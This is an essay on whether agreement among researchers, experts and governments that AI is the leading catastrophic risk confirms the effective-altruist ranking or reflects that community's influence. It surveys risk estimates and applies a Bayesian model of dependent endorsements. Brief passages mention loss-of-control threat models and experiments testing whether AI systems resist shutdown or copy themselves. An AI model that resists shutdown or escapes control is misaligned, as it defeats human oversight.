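# Is agreement that AI is the leading catastrophic risk independent confirmation or the spread of one community's view?

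## The effective-altruist ranking and the claim that others have confirmed it

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It took its name in 2011 and first became known for its work in global health, where the charity evaluator GiveWell looked for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, such as those that prevent malaria. Pierson and Gibert recount in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that over the following decade a growing share of the movement's money and attention went to threats to humanity's long-term future. In 2022 most of the money still went to global health, but most members now put a long-term cause first.

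A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the world, whether or not humanity survives. Existential risks are the subset that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. They include a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild.

Many effective altruists judge AI to be the largest existential risk of this century. This judgement, the effective-altruist ranking, was common in the movement before most academics, governments and machine-learning researchers took the idea seriously. Many people in those groups have since voiced concern, some of them in surveys of AI researchers. Some observers think these outsiders have confirmed the ranking, while others attribute their concern to diffusion, the spread of one community's conclusion or framing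 through its texts, people and institutions.

### Where the numbers come from

Concern about AI as a catastrophic risk predates the name "effective altruism". In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped nanotechnology and machine intelligence with nuclear holocaust as dangers that might decide whether humanity has a future. Six years later he organised a conference on catastrophic risks, according to EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks*. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the participants' guesses, from an informal questionnaire, about the chance of various disasters before 2100.

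Superintelligent AI ranked first only for extinction, where it tied with weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, each with a median guess of 5%. It came seventh of eight for the chance of killing at least a million people, at 10%, behind even nuclear terrorism. The median for a billion deaths from AI was also 5%, perhaps because respondents thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The respondents were also clearly not a fair sample, since they had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophic risk.

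The better-known figures come from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped to start effective altruism. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) went through them in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for the effective-altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

| Risk | Extinction before 2100: median guess in Sandberg and Bostrom | Existential catastrophe within 100 years: Ord's estimate, from Wiblin and colleagues |
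|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | no separate figure |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | no question | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | 19% | 1 in 6 |

By 2020, AI alone ranked first. Ord put its risk at three times that of engineered pandemics and a hundred times that of nuclear war or climate change, which made it more than half of the total risk. Ord reached the 1 in 10 figure for AI by multiplying two guesses, a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. Ord called the table subjective and did not expect the book's arguments to compel readers to accept the same numbers.

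The two totals, 19% and roughly 17%, are similar, which may be slight confirmation. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, discussed this kind of agreement with readers, saying that matching estimates could strengthen the case for Ord's or could come from anchoring, the pull of a number one has already seen. MichaelA added that the 2008 survey came from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked. The two sets of figures also measure different things, since Ord counted permanent collapse and permanent dystopia along with extinction.

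Ord's total risk estimate of 1 in 6 has spread further than his ranking of the risks behind it. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh mentioned the figure in a speech in Melbourne. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), which reported the speech, describes climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens as big issues but rogue AI as less concerning. Someone can repeat Ord's total, or worry about extinction in general, and still reject the claim that AI is the leading risk.

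### Silence, and then speech

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) looks back on a decade of disagreeing with effective altruists' focus on AI. Matthews attended the movement's 2015 conference as a journalist and found that AI dominated discussion. He then warned in a Vox article that speculation about a technology that did not exist was drawing the movement away from helping poor people and animals.

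Part of that scepticism came from the fact that only a small community seemed worried. Matthews reasoned that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock, but none of them were. Matthews now calls this reasoning a mistake. Those institutions turned out to be worse at prediction than they had seemed, or less interested in trying, and even most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would go.

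Matthews credits the early group because AI improved enormously and people from this community forecast it well. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made accurate predictions about AI in 2025, erring mostly by expecting too little revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. The missing statements have also since arrived, and anyone who doubted because of the silence could take them as confirmation, doubt less now, and credit the early group for getting there first, but Matthews does not make that argument. Matthews also says that the community's members shared an openness to the idea that AI could matter hugely but disagreed about its dangers, and still do, so the error of 2015 was not a failure to adopt the community's exact view of those dangers.

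That is good evidence that they were right about how fast AI would advance, but less direct evidence for their ranking. A group could foresee how powerful AI would become and still misjudge how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, or misjudge the risk from pandemics, which Ord ranks second.

Institutions' poor foresight in 2015 is a problem for anyone who wants to count official concern as confirmation now. Their concern can still count if they rarely raise false alarms, even if they miss most real dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that institutions speak up early about one in ten real dangers and one in a thousand imaginary ones. Their silence is then almost as likely when a danger is real (90%) as when it is imaginary (99.9%), so it is almost no evidence either way. But they are a hundred times likelier to speak up when the danger is real, so their concern is strong evidence.

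The one-in-a-thousand rate is too low if a determined and well-funded group can get institutions to speak about its favourite danger whether or not the danger is real. The two rates might then be more like 10% when the danger is real and 8% when it isn't, which would make speech nearly as uninformative as silence.

### The charge of influence

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru makes a similar charge in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). Gebru describes an overwhelmingly white and male movement, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, that has gained "alarming levels of influence" and now drives the AI research agenda. Gebru argues that this has led to a race to spread harmful systems in the name of AI safety.

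DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents a later paper in which she and the philosopher Émile Torres extend the criticism to a family of futurist ideologies that includes effective altruism. They argue that talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps the builders of AI evade accountability for harming marginalised groups. In its summary of the paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists current and former billionaires who together backed these ideologies with tens of billions of dollars, among them Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen.

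This shows that the means for diffusion existed. But the list includes both people who fund warnings about AI and people who mostly want to build it faster, and the summary connects the money with efforts to create artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Money for building such systems does not explain why an official would come to fear them.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, comes closer to explaining how the community's view could have spread. He told Pierson and Gibert that early discussions of AI safety on internet forums had "really infiltrated" academic and public debate, helped by philanthropic money and media attention on a scale that universities find hard to match. Pierson was less sure about the effects and pointed to the many jobs and grants in AI ethics that have nothing to do with existential risk. Neither Gebru nor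 Thorstad shows that any particular scientist or minister holds a view because of this influence. Showing that would take a record of who met whom and who received which grants and fellowships.

Counting the effective altruists among those who agree would not show whether the agreement is independent either. AI safety groups are often displacing effective-altruism groups on university campuses, according to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, so a student may now adopt the ranking without ever encountering effective altruism by name.

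### Films, chatbots and who built them

A reader who replied under Matthews's post doubted that the movement had made much difference. The idea of machines that turn on people was widespread in popular culture, through films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). Given the recent progress of language models, the reader suggested, the Pope and the United Nations might have made the same statements without the AI safety movement. The reader also noted that the Australian government seemed to stress deepfake pornography and jobs more than extinction when discussing a possible AI safety institute.

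The reply combines two causes, films and recent progress in AI, and the second is the better explanation. Films cannot explain the timing of officials' concern, because *The Terminator* had been out for three decades when Matthews found officials silent in 2015. At most, films gave officials a ready-made picture of the risk, and they gave effective altruists the same picture. Recent progress in AI does fit the timing. It may be what statisticians call a common cause, something that moves several groups to the same view without any of them copying another.

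The blogger henryaj complicates that explanation in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Two early effective altruists, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped invent the training method that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Others in the movement worked out early that larger models improve predictably, which made spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training one much less risky. If so, the supposedly outside cause was partly the movement's own work, though henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway.

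The point matters a lot for judging whether the movement did good, but less for judging what the agreement is evidence for. An official who became worried because of what they saw a chatbot do has looked at evidence about AI rather than taken the movement's word for it, whoever built the chatbot.

### Four explanations

A minister who now says that AI is the greatest threat to humanity's survival may have reached that conclusion independently, without getting it, or the argument for it, from people who already held it. Alternatively, a common cause, such as the release of ChatGPT, may have alarmed the minister and many other people at about the same time.

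The remaining two are forms of diffusion, and both need exposure, meaning contact with the arguments or members of a community that already held the view. In adoption on the merits, the minister hears the case from an effective altruist, assesses it and finds it sound. In adoption on trust, the minister accepts the view because of who holds it. MichaelA is unusually candid about doing this and reports moving significantly towards Ord's numbers based on "merely knowing that these are Ord’s views", because Ord was clearly intelligent and had thought about the subject for much longer.

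More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. Matthews heard the arguments in 2015 and rejected them, changed position largely because AI advanced, and now trusts this community "much, much more", which Matthews admits is a blunt heuristic. Matthews also now works for the organisation once called Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder. For whole professions and governments, it makes sense to look at the proportions in which the explanations apply, which may differ between, say, machine-learning researchers and civil servants.

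Ord expected from the start that people would become concerned both by seeing the same evidence and through the community's influence. In the 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he predicted that people would wake up to these risks when near misses and plain signs of the technologies' power became impossible to ignore, and he hoped that "people in this community" would wake them sooner. Concern did spread, but that alone cannot show which of the two caused it.

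Knowing the proportions would not show whether the ranking is correct, either. Thorstad, who thinks existential risk is not very high, told Pierson and Gibert that the movement's interest in the far future comes partly from transhumanism, an older current of thought about using technology to go beyond human limits. But he immediately added that the ideas have arguments behind them. A view can be right even if it started in a small, odd circle, and thousands of people can separately reach a wrong one if they all grew up watching the same films. The proportions do affect how much one more believer should move somebody who already knows the original arguments, because a minister who worked the matter out alone adds a new line of reasoning, while one who trusted an adviser only repeats the adviser's opinion.

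## Establishing what each group agrees on

Effective altruists rank AI above other catastrophic risks, but many of the statements people cite to support this ranking don't compare AI with any other risk. It helps to distinguish three claims: that AI could cause a catastrophe, that it is among the largest risks, and that it is the largest.

A person's probability for an AI catastrophe doesn't show where they rank AI unless they also give figures for the other dangers, as Ord did. Someone who puts 10% on an AI catastrophe and 20% on an engineered pandemic is more worried about AI than someone who puts 1% on AI and 0.1% on everything else, but only the second person ranks AI first. The ranking also depends on the kind of catastrophe. In the 2008 conference survey, AI ranked much higher for extinction than for a million deaths.

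### A median of 5%

The best-known evidence about machine-learning researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Nearly all respondents got one of three questions, picked at random, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

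| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| From human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| From future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

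The 5% in the last row doesn't reliably show how AI ranks against the other risks in Ord's table, even though both cover 100 years. AI would still rank first with that number, above engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, but the ranking would combine one group's estimate for AI with another person's estimates for everything else. People who put 5% on AI may give high percentages in general, and nobody asked them about pandemics.

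The middle row shows why the figures shouldn't be read too precisely. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher answers. The questions were assigned at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very unlikely events. Grace doubts that this explains the 5%, because a researcher who meant one in a million would more likely write 0% or 1%. Still, the 5% median is only a rough guess, and skilled forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100.

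The guess has also been surprisingly stable. Besides answering the extinction questions, all respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. From 2022 to 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave this outcome 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and researchers brought forward their forecast for such machines by 13 years.

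Researchers don't seem to have ignored the danger at first and then changed their minds. Matthews found no joint statements from computer scientists in 2015, but when AI Impacts surveyed them a year later, the typical respondent already gave a disaster a 5% chance. Support for more research on AI safety did grow, from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace still described its results as coming soon. Other researchers still use the 2023 answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for example, compares 241 AI models' replies to the first question in the table with those of the 1,321 researchers. The models learned from human writing, including writing about this risk, so their 10% adds little as a separate opinion.

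*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure a change in opinion, and respondents could want a slowdown because of jobs or misinformation rather than catastrophic risk.

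### Earlier polls

Some computer scientists took the risk of an AI takeover seriously long before effective altruism existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the AI researcher Donald Michie's poll of 67 British and American colleagues in the early 1970s. One question asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it considered the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

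In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, asking them to assume that machines able to do most human jobs would one day exist and to estimate how likely various long-run effects were. The average probability of an existential catastrophe was 24% among people from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host the conferences that the first two groups attended, and those groups were also much more likely to reply (65% and 49%, against 29% and 10%). They differed from the two technical groups in other ways, so contact with Bostrom may not explain their higher estimates. But the estimates depended heavily on who was asked, and the lower figures are also uncertain because only 29 top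 authors and 26 Greek researchers replied.

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report a 2019 survey of 524 researchers from two of the conferences that AI Impacts also used. The median probability the researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, so the median has not always been 5%. About 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but they may not all have been worried about extinction, because Zhang and colleagues described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The researchers also thought it less important than the American public did to manage value alignment, defined as keeping AI safe, trustworthy and in line with human values.

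Researchers in the field disagree even about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite for comparison, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that machines better than people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such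 questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair for the question with five outcomes, but it does not apply to the three extinction questions, which have medians at least as high and ask about future AI without assuming that anybody builds such a machine. His other complaint is harder to answer. He doubted that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and nobody asked them to back up their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, similarly complained that the questions named no mechanism by which people would die out.

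Grace told Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she adds that many people had assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. She argues that even unreliable guesses are enough to show that this assumption was wrong. I think that justifies using the survey to show that some researchers are concerned, but it leaves open whether the 5% figure is anywhere near the truth.

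Effective altruists helped fund the survey. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and critics told Scientific American that the framing may reflect this. People close to the movement therefore wrote the questions, but Grace has good evidence that most of the answers came from outside it. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject a little or very little, the median was still 5%.

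Committed believers therefore did not produce the median. But the same fact makes the 5% weaker evidence, because some respondents had barely considered the question. They are less likely than most to have copied the movement's view or to have worked out their own.

Sceptics may still have stayed away, as Dietterich did, and 85% of those invited did not respond. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, only a dozen replied, two of whom mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey also left out the main AI ethics conferences, where researchers tend to focus on present harms.

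### The top worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking for the probability of extinction hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024, the team, based at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had written AI preprints and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to as many as three.

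Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers. Another 4.0% concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people use it.

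Existential risk looks especially minor here partly because the categories are narrow. If no answer fell under both headings, existential risk and alignment together would make up 7.4% and rank fourth, just ahead of jobs. Misuse could also cover anything from cheating in exams to engineered viruses. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind.

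The sample is no better than AI Impacts'. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were about 4% of those invited, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

The two surveys can both be right. A researcher can give extinction from AI a 5% chance and still name false information as the top worry, because they think AI is nearly certain to spread it. The London question records only what comes first in each person's mind, so a danger that everyone takes seriously but nobody puts first would score zero.

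AI Impacts' own results show the same pattern. Its staff asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues rank the scenarios by level of concern. False information comes first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals comes seventh.

A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and many effective altruists would add the loss of all future generations. Anyone who believed the 5% and ranked dangers this way would find it hard to put misinformation first. The gap between the surveys therefore suggests that most researchers either don't rank dangers this way or don't believe the 5% firmly enough to act on it. The effective-altruist ranking depends on this method as much as on the probability, so a researcher can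 share the movement's concern about extinction without sharing its priorities.

London respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment than those who did not think so (5% compared with 1%).

Karanam reads the answers as a sign that the language of existential risk has moved from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into the mainstream. The evidence is that academics and industry researchers mentioned existential risk about equally often, and that a somewhat larger group mentioned control or alignment. These answers could reflect the spread of one community's view, but people who had simply watched the same AI systems improve could have given them too.

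### Experts on AI risk

Specialists in AI risk give more alarming figures than respondents to either survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's responses, and can revise their ratings over several rounds. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments carried on as usual. They put it at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and at 16.6% for races between developers or states.

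The threshold for a "catastrophe" is fairly low here. It includes any event that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. The percentages also look high when combined, since if the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one of them becoming a catastrophe by late 2030 would be nearly 90%. The panel did not mean that, because the risks overlap a great deal, but the high combined figure is a reason not to compare these percentages with Ord's.

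More importantly, the experts compared AI risks only with one another, so we can't tell from the study whether a panel of virologists rating 24 kinds of pandemic would have given higher or lower figures. The final ratings are also not 272 separate judgements, because under the Delphi method each expert had seen what the others thought.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more guarded about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. It treats the danger as a research priority but describes assessing it as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Experiments have tested component abilities, such as whether a system resists being shut down or can copy itself, but have not shown that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

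Individual researchers go much further. In September 2026, CBS News reported a warning from a senior Anthropic researcher (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that other prominent figures had backed the warning, and quoted Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But Christiano was an early effective altruist, so his warning can't count as confirmation from outside that movement.

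### Lists that include other dangers

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mentions other dangers besides AI. Hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed the statement, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

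DailyAI, a news site, described the statement as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which is only loosely accurate. The word "alongside" puts AI in the same class as the other two without ranking them. A signatory could believe that AI is ten times as dangerous as nuclear war, or a tenth as dangerous. The statement is also about priorities, and a smaller risk can deserve priority if people have neglected it or can easily reduce it. The statement is good evidence that the signatories consider AI one of the largest risks, but it isn't evidence that they rank it first.

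RAND, an American research organisation, covered six hazards in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) for the US government: AI, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. This list also places AI among the largest risks, but a 2022 law had largely set it, and RAND did not name AI as the largest.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* comes closer to a true ranking, because the Forum asks more than a thousand people in business, government, universities and elsewhere to rate 33 risks by severity. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The four risks above it on the ten-year list were extreme weather, the collapse of ecosystems, critical changes to the Earth's systems, and misinformation.

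Effective altruists would reasonably object that this does not test their ranking. The Forum's definition of a global risk includes serious damage to the world's economy, population or natural resources that falls far short of extinction, and ten years is a short horizon for judging the whole century. Still, this is one of the few exercises in which people outside the movement have rated AI against a long list of other dangers, and they did not put it first.

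### What governments have said

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. They agreed that the most capable AI models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it does not compare AI with other dangers.

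The discussions at the summit were more cautious still, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Delegates talked about misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI" and the effects of AI on society. On rogue AI, they considered current systems "relatively easily controlled" and agreed that these "do not present an existential risk". They accepted that future systems might be different, but also that the danger might never materialise.

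Not everyone accepted the emphasis on extreme risks. In a speech in London on the first day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, described an older patient who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Effective altruists mean something quite different by "existential".

A government's statements at an AI summit may differ from how it ranks AI against other dangers. Britain's National Risk Register, published three months before the Bletchley summit, gave pandemics the highest score for impact. It listed AI among long-running "chronic" risks, which it did not score, and its examples of AI risks were misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness.

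None of these groups collectively ranks AI as the leading catastrophic risk, although some of their members do. The agreement to be explained is mostly on the weakest claim, that AI could cause a catastrophe, with some support for ranking it among the largest risks.

| Group | AI could cause a catastrophe | AI is among the largest risks | AI is the largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers (AI Impacts, 2023) | Yes: medians of 5% or 10% for extinction or similar | Not asked | Not asked |
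| AI researchers (University College London, 2024) | The top worry of 3.4%; the others may also think it possible | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI experts (Delphi study, 2025) | Yes, though with a low bar for "catastrophe" | Not asked | Not asked |
| Signatories of the 2023 statement | Yes, including extinction | Yes | No order given |
| RAND (2024) | Yes | Yes, as one of six hazards | No |
| World Economic Forum respondents (2026 report) | Severe harm, not necessarily catastrophe | Fifth over ten years, 30th over two | No |
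| Governments at Bletchley (2023) | Yes, from the most capable models | No comparison made | No comparison made |

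## How much agreement is worth when sources are not independent

Suppose machine-learning researchers and governments had not only agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe but also, after effective altruists did, ranked it as the leading catastrophic risk. For someone undecided, the three endorsements together could be strong evidence for that ranking or barely stronger than one, depending on how the two later groups reached their view. Probability theory gives a way to work out the difference.

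### Three endorsements

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because the claim is a quarter as likely to be true as to be false. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that any group that studies the question endorses the ranking with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. These invented numbers describe a decent but fallible judge. One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Someone who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.

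If all three groups judge independently, their ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The odds become 27 to 4, a probability of 87%.

Multiplying is correct only if the endorsements are conditionally independent. This means that if you already knew whether the ranking was true, learning that one group endorsed it would not help you predict whether another group will. Groups can be independent in this sense and still agree most of the time. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, gives the example of two students who each get five in six logic questions right. They will give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time without looking at each other's papers, because both are good at logic.

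### Copying

Now let the effective altruists judge first. Each of the other two groups copies them with probability c, and otherwise judges for itself. Once the effective altruists have endorsed the ranking, a later group endorses it with probability c + 0.6(1 − c) if it is true and c + 0.2(1 − c) if it is false. The likelihood ratio for all three endorsements is therefore:

3 × [(c + 0.6(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))]²

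| Chance that a later group copies (c) | Likelihood ratio of three endorsements | Probability that the ranking is true, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 1 | 3 | 43% |

Even if the later groups copy only half the time (c = 0.5), the ratio falls by four-fifths. This is because copied endorsements appear whether the ranking is true or false, and an observer cannot tell them from independent ones.

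In practice the onlooker doesn't know c either. If they start out thinking it equally likely that both later groups judged for themselves and that both copied, seeing three endorsements raises their probability of copying from 50% to 85%, because three endorsements are much more likely with copying (28%) than without it (5%). Weighting the 87% for independent judgment and the 43% for copying by these updated probabilities gives about 50%, compared with 65% for a simple average. Agreement is itself some evidence of copying, so it takes other evidence, such as dates and citations, to show that the groups judged for themselves.

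### Hearing the idea from somebody else

In this model, copying is much narrower than influence. Suppose machine-learning researchers had never considered the ranking until an effective altruist gave them a book about it. They study the case and, like any other group in the example, endorse the ranking with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Their endorsement still has a likelihood ratio of 3. If governments do the same, the combined ratio is still 27. The book led the researchers to consider the question, but their endorsement is evidence because they would probably not have given it if the ranking had been false.

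The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, puts this in a general form. If X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is:

(ratio for X alone) × P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

Y's agreement adds support whenever the second factor is greater than 1. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the belief without relying on X, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. People who do a good job of adopting a view on its merits take the second route.

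People often adopt a view from others and then check it. Barnett imagines a student who copies a classmate's answer and then checks it, with a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. A group that treated the ranking this way would always keep it if it were true and keep it half the time if it were false, so its endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2. But if the student never actually changes a copied answer, the checking gives other people no further evidence.

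Exposure can also change how well a group judges. A charming speaker might raise the chance of endorsement to 0.9 if the ranking is true and 0.6 if it is false, which cuts the ratio of the two from 3 to 1.5. A clear argument might instead move the chances to 0.8 and 0.1, which raises the ratio to 8. We would need experiments and surveys to learn which is closer to what happens when outsiders hear the case about AI.

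### Counting the people who said no

A group that studies the ranking and rejects it also provides evidence. The probability that a group rejects the ranking is 0.4 if the ranking is true and 0.8 if it is false, a ratio of 0.5. Two independent endorsements and one rejection therefore multiply the onlooker's odds by 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.5, which raises the probability from 20% to 53%. Counting only the endorsements would raise it to 69%.

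Rejections matter even more where copying is common. A group that copied would have endorsed the ranking, so a group that rejects it must have judged for itself, and its rejection halves the odds whatever the value of c. At c = 0.9, each later endorsement multiplies the odds by only about 1.04, so it takes about sixteen endorsements to cancel one rejection.

If nobody asked a group to compare AI with other dangers, it is no evidence either way that the group has not ranked AI first. Most of the groups whose views are on record were not asked. What they did say is still evidence, but weaker than an endorsement of the ranking. If the probability that a group says AI could cause a catastrophe is 0.9 when the ranking is true and 0.6 when it is false, that statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Three groups saying so independently give a combined ratio of about 3.4, only slightly more than a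 single endorsement of the ranking.

### Do followers add anything?

Goldman asks what a layperson should make of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Such a follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the second factor in the formula is 1 / 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. This holds even though the followers, who share all the guru's beliefs, are exactly as reliable as the guru.

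A follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds no evidence if that rate is the same for true claims as for false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". He also rejects the suggestion that we should treat experts as independent until we learn otherwise, because people in the same field have so often learned from the same third person.

Barnett quotes Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly, who take opposite sides in a debate about how to respond to disagreement but both discount opinions that are not independent.

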